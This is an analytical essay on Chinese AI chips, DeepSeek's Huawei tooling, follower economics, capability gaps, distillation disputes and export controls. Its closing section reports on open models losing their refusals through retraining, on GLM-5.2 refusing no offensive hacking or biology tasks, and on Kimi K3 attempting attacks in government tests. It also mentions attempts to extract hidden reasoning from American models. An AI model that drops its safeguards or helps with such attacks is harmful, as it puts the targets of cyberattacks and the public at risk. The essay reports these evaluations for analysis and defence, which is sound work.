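In the chip industry, people have used the phrase mostly about the machines that make chips. In spring 2025 SiCarrier, a little-known Chinese company, presented a range of these machines at the trade fair Semicon China. It said it was making progress in lithography, the step in which a machine uses light to print a circuit's pattern onto silicon. The Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES ran the headline *China semiconductor's Deepseek moment?* above an article that reported scepticism. According to All About Industries, Chinese trade media called the company's appearance the "DeepSeek moment of the domestic semiconductor industry". Visitors to the fair saw only photographs of the machines, although an employee said that all of them were in mass production. SiCarrier claimed to be near the world's leaders only in certain classes of equipment, such as machines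 for 28-nanometre chips, which leading factories first made more than a decade ago.

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Hutcheson (2025), in *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"*, a note for the chip analysts TechInsights, quotes a post on X that made a bolder claim, calling Chinese work on a simpler and cheaper EUV light source "a DeepSeek moment for lithography". Hutcheson asks whether this work would follow the same course as DeepSeek. In his account, the media first showed China racing ahead, but that image faded as people realised that DeepSeek had combined new ideas with Western technology, so the phrase here suggests something close to a false alarm.

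That is too harsh on R1, which was cheap and good, but his doubts about the light source are reasonable. A working light source is only one part of a lithography machine. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that China's government made lithography a priority long before the American export controls. Yet China bought enough of ASML's older machines to account for 42% of the company's sales in the third quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Decoding China’s Lithography Push to Challenge ASML* (2025).

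Huawei's Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, look like a more natural candidate, but no established outlet seems to have called them a "DeepSeek moment". A chipmaker like Huawei can't repeat what DeepSeek did. Once DeepSeek had trained R1, anyone could download it, and each additional copy cost almost nothing. Huawei has to manufacture every chip, and at each stage it depends on factories that are years behind.

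One problem is yield, the share of chips that work. Defects are scattered across a silicon wafer, so the chance that a chip has none falls exponentially as its area grows. If a wafer had 0.2 defects per square centimetre, for example, about 26% of 665-square-millimetre dies (single pieces of silicon) would be free of defects, compared with about 45% of 400-square-millimetre dies. Huawei reduced its die size by almost exactly this much between its 2025 and 2026 processors, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, also fits only about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC. The biggest current shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep a processor from sitting idle.

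Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. By contrast, R1 came four months after o1. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei will make only 1.5 million processors in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Huawei's processors are also weaker, their total computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

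Huawei has responded by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend processors across 16 racks so that they work as one system, whereas Nvidia's comparable system links 72. Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei competes best. But the method requires more chips, which Huawei is short of.

The Ascend is not clearly cheap either. At an assumed price of $20,000, the version with faster memory provides 0.10 trillion operations per second per dollar, compared with 0.34 for Nvidia's $40,000 B300. The two chips provide the same memory speed per dollar, which matters more for some kinds of work. So the Ascend at best matches Nvidia on performance per dollar, and it is not close to the frontier or available in large numbers.

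### DeepSeek's software for Huawei's chips

Software is the one part of this gap that a company can close quickly. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released tools that anyone can use to program Huawei's Ascend chips, two weeks after Huawei presented its next generation of processors. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software, and their programs need a lot of rewriting to run on other chips, so they have a strong reason to keep buying from Nvidia.

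The main tool in the release is TileLang, a programming language that DeepSeek describes as simpler than CUDA. A developer writes an operation once at a fairly high level, and TileLang translates it into instructions for each chip. DeepSeek had already used it on Nvidia's hardware for most of the operations in training V4. The journalist 龙玥 describes the release's five other components in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”*. DeepGEMM speeds up matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation. DeepEP moves data between chips. FlashMLA handles attention, the step in which a model relates each word to earlier ones, and speeds it up for long texts. TileKernels covers simpler calculations and memory access, and DeepSelect picks out data. Each of the five corresponds to a component DeepSeek had already released for Nvidia's chips.

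DeepSeek reported that in several important tests the components ran close to the hardware's limit, though this is the company's own measurement, and the limit is that of a much weaker chip. The work still addresses a real weakness, as Epoch AI had noted that Huawei's immature software probably makes its chips perform worse in practice than on paper. Good tools can remove that extra loss, but they cannot make the chips themselves faster or help SMIC produce more of them.

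DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears to see it similarly. According to 钛媒体's *deepseek为什么要在此时拥抱华为？*, a contributed article and so a weaker source, he told investors in July that training a top model would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950. He also said Huawei's linked systems could fully replace Nvidia's on performance and price, which is more favourable than Epoch AI's figures for single chips. But he said the main bottleneck was Huawei's production capacity. DeepSeek has reportedly ordered 160,000 Ascend chips, fewer than his estimate for one top model, and delivery could take a year. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that he expected the first training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest. DeepSeek is also helping Huawei design later chips, according to The Information's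 *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*.

### A shock, a forecast or a goal

Pajot uses the phrase in two senses in one memo. At the start, a DeepSeek moment is a shock to the industry's American leaders. Pajot compares it to the alarm in Silicon Valley when Huawei sold smartphones with unexpectedly advanced chips, and suspects that some of the surprise was faked. By the end, it is a goal, something that "should instead inspire Europe to rise to the challenge".

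Pajot observes that being first did not give the American companies a lasting advantage. He argues that if efficiency now counts as well as computing power, European companies have a better chance than before, because many already design small, specialised models. He thinks DeepSeek took a position that should have been Europe's, given the continent's long history in open-source software. He wants Europeans to treat AI as a public good, share computing and researchers, and support open projects such as OpenEuroLLM, instead of copying the American race to build larger models.

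Pajot acknowledges that distillation had reproduced expensive models cheaply but had not yet produced much better ones, that Europe would still need data centres, and that the joint industrial policy he recommends seemed remote. He says less about how DeepSeek could afford to work this way. Its backer, High-Flyer, didn't press for a quick profit. Europeans can copy DeepSeek's published methods for free, but they would have to find a similarly patient backer.

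Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi's forecast about robots has a different weakness. If enough people believe it, the robots will not be a surprise when they arrive, just as V4 was not. In forecasts and goals of this kind, the phrase still means catching up cheaply, but the catch-up no longer has to be unexpected.

*Beyond Sputnik*, published by People's Daily Online on 13 July 2026, described the phrase as "a widely recognized label for China's transformative, cost-effective technological breakthroughs". People's Daily is the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, so this is close to an official definition. It includes the low cost but leaves out the surprise and the idea of a follower catching up with a leader. It also limits the phrase to China, which would rule out Pajot's hopes for Europe. "Transformative" is a stronger word than most Western analysts would use; Pajot,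 for example, called R1 an optimisation of existing technology.

Pajot and People's Daily Online both reject the comparison with Sputnik. Pajot rejects it because R1 was not a scientific first. People's Daily Online objects to the politics, arguing that "Sputnik moment" presents any Chinese success as a threat and justifies a confrontation between blocs. Its criticism of the language has some merit, and "warning shot" is a good example of such language. It also argues that China develops technology as a public good for all humanity, in keeping with thousands of years of Chinese thought about harmony.

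DeepSeek gave its models away, which supports this reading. But Pajot describes open models as a way for China to win users and influence abroad, especially in emerging countries, and to get around barriers in the American industry. The article's list of Chinese breakthroughs also includes hypersonic systems, which are mainly weapons. The dated statements by Xi Jinping that it quotes in support are from 2022 and 2023, before R1 existed, so they are evidence of official policy and not of DeepSeek's aims.

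## What the cases show about catching up cheaply

### Why following costs less

The first company to build a new kind of model has to pay for the ideas that fail along the way. Before OpenAI made o1, nobody could be sure that training a model to write out long reasoning would work so well. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1's announcement, and by then it knew that the approach worked and roughly how good the results could be.

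Followers can also learn from published research. Lambert's *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (2026) traces one of K3's main components to Gated Delta Networks, a design with roots in academic research that appeared in late 2024. Moonshot built a related design into K3 within two years. Even if a leader publishes nothing, its product is on sale, so a follower can study the outputs and guess at the techniques. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot also does this.

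A follower can also distil a stronger model by sending it many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. This replaces some of the expert-written examples and trial and error that the leader paid for.

Waiting also saves money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published in the week of the January 2025 crash. Laboratories constantly find ways to get the same result from less computing. Most of these improvements are small (about 1.2-fold), some are twofold, and a very few are tenfold. Chips improve too. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year.

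Suppose a leader spends $100 million on training a model, and the cost of reaching the same capability falls fourfold a year. A follower could match the model for $50 million after six months, about $40 million after eight months (4^(−8/12) ≈ 40%), and $25 million after a year. It would need no special skill as long as it kept up with the field's general progress. The leader could retrain its old model at the same discount, but it would rather spend the money on a better one.

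The result depends heavily on the rate, and the fourfold figure is a guess. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, the follower in the example would still pay 71% of the leader's cost.

Amodei applied the same reasoning to V3. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, 9 to 12 months earlier. By his estimate, a year's progress should cut the cost of such a model to as little as a quarter. He halved that again because V3 was weaker, so a model that cost an eighth as much would have been "totally normal". If Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, an eighth would be $3.75 million, which is less than DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million. Amodei runs a competitor and chose the allowance for quality himself, so his calculation doesn't prove that DeepSeek did nothing unusual,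 and he praised its engineering. But V3's later date is enough to explain much of the difference in cost.

Amodei thought another reason for R1's low cost was that reasoning training was still new. Spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies could afford to do it well. He expected this to end quickly as spending on this stage rose into the hundreds of millions. His forecast has not proved very accurate. Willison (2025) quotes Lambert as saying that some Chinese laboratories with top-tier models started building them only after DeepSeek's success, and that many took just six months to roughly match the best open models. K3 then arrived sooner than Amodei had expected.

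Followers also achieve some of their savings themselves. Moonshot says changes to K3's design, data and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which was a year older. If the company's figure is right, those changes would account for a good part of a fourfold annual fall.

### How far behind the followers are

Testers usually measure the capability gap by finding an earlier leading model that did equally well and counting the months between the two releases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used this method for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* for Epoch AI. The estimates for K3 are looser judgements by Lambert, Mowshowitz and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher.

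| Follower's model | Who estimated the gap | Basis | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models of January to September 2025 | AISI | Hacking tests | 6 to 10 |
| R1-0528 (May 2025) | Epoch AI | General benchmarks | Roughly 4 to 11 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | CAISI | Suite of benchmarks | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 |
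| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Lambert | Benchmarks and rankings | 3 to 5 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Mowshowitz | Benchmarks and users' reports | 6 (at least 4) |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Greenblatt | Mathematics done without written steps | About 8 |
| GLM-5.3 (later in 2026) | Barry | Index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 |

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was further behind Claude models on a long hacking task than on short ones. AISI gave it five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, which involved 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI has few of these long tests and treats them as weaker evidence. But real attacks are long, so the larger gap is probably more relevant.

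K3 did better on the same network but was still well behind. A week after K3's launch, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The best American models ran arbitrary code on the target in about 20 cases, and K3 in none. The gap in scores is hard to convert into months because American models had made one of their largest jumps in hacking ability in April, so K3 could be far below them and only a few months behind.

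The three estimates for K3 differ partly because they measure different things. Lambert looked at overall rankings, whereas Greenblatt judged the base model, before the later training that teaches it to reason and use tools. Mowshowitz thinks K3 was closer to the frontier in that later training and further behind in the base model. K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index also put it about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, though ahead of Google and Meta. So six months seems the best single figure for mid-2026. The gap was longer for most of 2025, but AI was advancing faster by mid-2026, so six months contained more progress.

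The gap looks smallest on the day of a release, which is also when headlines are written. As Mowshowitz points out, China seems to fall another day behind for each day it releases nothing. If a company releases a model every six months, and each is four months behind on the day it appears, then the company's best model is ten months behind just before the next release and seven months behind on average. China's laboratories release at different times, so the country's gap varies less than any one company's.

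First impressions also tend to favour the newcomer. Moonshot ran all of K3's benchmarks at maximum effort, and its servers were so busy that few people could try the model on hard problems of their own.

Matching a result is also easier than reaching it first, because the follower has a target that someone else has shown can be reached. If the leader stopped, the follower would have to choose its own direction and pay for its own failures. Mowshowitz believes this change would be so expensive that China would need a long time to take the lead even if American companies paused. Lambert is less sure. He regards K3 as evidence that Chinese laboratories can do more than follow, and thinks it should raise most people's estimate of the chance that China takes the lead outright. K3 ranked first for website code, but that is a narrow lead. No Chinese model had led on general ability by then, so Mowshowitz's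 view is better supported for now.

### The dispute over distillation

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". American laboratories had made specific accusations in September. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and that OpenAI said users connected to Moonshot had tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models.

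Lambert had argued in July that distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". He thinks Moonshot solves many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic, and solves them well. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House before he joined OpenAI, also thought distillation could not explain away K3's performance. His opinion carries some weight because his employer would benefit from the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly contributed to K3's performance but accounts for nowhere near all of it.

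The amount of text involved may explain why both sides can find support. If each of the 23 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, which is a generous assumption, they would total 230 billion tokens, or about 1.5% of the 15.5 trillion Moonshot used to train K2. That is too little to build a base model. But companies use far less data in the later stages of training, so the exchanges could make a large difference there. This fits Mowshowitz's view that K3 was closest to the frontier in those stages.

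K3's poor hacking results may be another clue that it was distilled from Fable. Fable refuses many hacking requests, so a model that learned largely from its answers would have few good examples to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests distillation as a possible explanation. Other possible explanations are that Moonshot left hacking out of K3's training data or that K3 is worse at complex reasoning about code.

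The strongest evidence against Lambert came in late November, when Reuters reported that better safeguards against distillation had slowed both Moonshot and Z.ai. If distillation had been helping only a little, blocking it should have had little effect. Moonshot also turned to Google's and Meta's models, which it probably wouldn't have done for a trivial benefit. The sources were anonymous, and the one who described Z.ai's delay blamed the safeguards only in part. Still, Lambert's "relatively small degree" now looks too low, and the committee's "much" remains hard to reconcile with the skill needed to train the base models.

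American companies also copy from Chinese ones. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used DeepSeek's architecture and outputs from Kimi models to build Inkling, its first model. Lambert calls Inkling strong but not in the same class as K3. Thinking Machines was well funded and copied from the best open models, yet it still ended up behind them, which is some evidence that copying alone is not enough to catch up.

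### Cheap models and large budgets

When training becomes more efficient, Amodei argued, a company can either build the same model for less or build a better one for the same money. He said companies choose the second because better models are so valuable, and he predicted that American laboratories would go on spending billions. Gregory Allen, of the American think tank CSIS, also disagreed with the many people who concluded from R1 that large computing budgets were a waste of money. He told a congressional committee that it was wrong to infer from DeepSeek that good AI does not need huge numbers of advanced chips.

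He was right. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the plans Fortune reported in October 2026 total as much as $740 billion for 2026. This spending shows what executives believe, and they could be overbuilding.

The followers' own behaviour is better evidence, since they have the most to gain from doing without chips. High-Flyer had funded DeepSeek, but in 2026 DeepSeek was seeking outside investors, and Liang told them that one top model would need tens of thousands of Nvidia's newest chips. Moonshot had to stop selling subscriptions within days of launching K3. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own machines, which helps a company that has too few of its own.

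When the computing cost of a task falls fourfold, total spending rises, as in the Jevons paradox, only if people run more than four times as many tasks. So far they seem to be doing so, but spending on training has also grown and is hard to separate from spending on running tasks.

Cheap models could still shrink budgets in another way. Ball argues that strong open-weight models discourage investment by forcing the leading laboratories to charge less. Lambert agrees that this would leave the laboratories with less profit to reinvest and make it harder for them to raise money, but he welcomes the slowdown because it would give society more time to adapt. This is a stronger argument that budgets could shrink than the one investors acted on in January 2025, but spending plans had not visibly fallen by late 2026.

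### Limits on chips and copying

Two days after the January crash, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Amodei disagreed, arguing that DeepSeek had too many chips for scarcity to be the main cause of its efficiency. It reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which he guessed was a third to a half of what a major American AI company owned. He thought the controls could never have stopped China from getting tens of thousands of chips but could stop it from getting millions, because a billion dollars of trade is much easier to hide than a hundred billion.

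Chinese companies legally avoided some of the controls by renting Nvidia's chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule against this, which took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

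The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 counts for roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 of them. DeepSeek could have run R1's reasoning training on 512 H800s without reaching the limit, but the 2,048 it used to train V3 would have exceeded it. The rule therefore affects building new base models far more than making cheap additions to existing ones.

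Reuters described the likely effects on 26 November in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), carried by The Business Times. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, that month, but the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Moonshot trains its models on rented computers abroad. If it lost access to all of them, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more. Kimi K4 would then appear around mid-2027, according to Constantin.

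In the earlier illustration, a company whose models were always four months behind on release day would be sixteen months behind, instead of ten, just before each new release. This assumes the release-day gap stays at four months, which is optimistic for a company with less computing power. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

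Both companies are adapting. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, while Z.ai has partly opened a data centre that runs on Chinese chips. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with a new design, and says it performs like models three or four times its size. If outside tests confirm this, it will be a good example of what Brookings had in mind. But Z.ai still wants to finish the large model, so efficiency has not replaced computing power in this case either.

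### What a short gap means for safety

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these options for good. Anyone with a copy can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Some open models rarely refuse them even without this training. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests.

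AISI therefore treats the capability gap as the time defenders have to prepare after a dangerous skill first appears in a closed model and before it reaches a model anyone can download. With a gap of four to seven months, a company that learns of a new kind of attack in January may need to have fixed its systems by May. Low prices make this worse. A long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

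K3 is probably not disastrous in this respect. On a network with no active defenders, it completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. Mowshowitz put the chance that people would regret its open release at around 10%, and the chance that the release would be a serious mistake at about 2%. He worries much more about an open model as capable as Mythos Preview, which he expected within a few months of K3. Lambert thinks that even Mythos would do relatively little harm if its weights were public. But he expects far more dangerous models later, and he values the gap as a buffer for the same reason AISI does.

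They disagree mainly about how much time the world has before open models become seriously dangerous. Lambert warns that heavy restrictions on open models would only delay the inevitable and might persuade governments that they no longer need to prepare. But if the November rules hold back GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 by several months, defenders will have those months to repair software, although the weights of GLM-5.2 will stay on the computers of everyone who has downloaded them.
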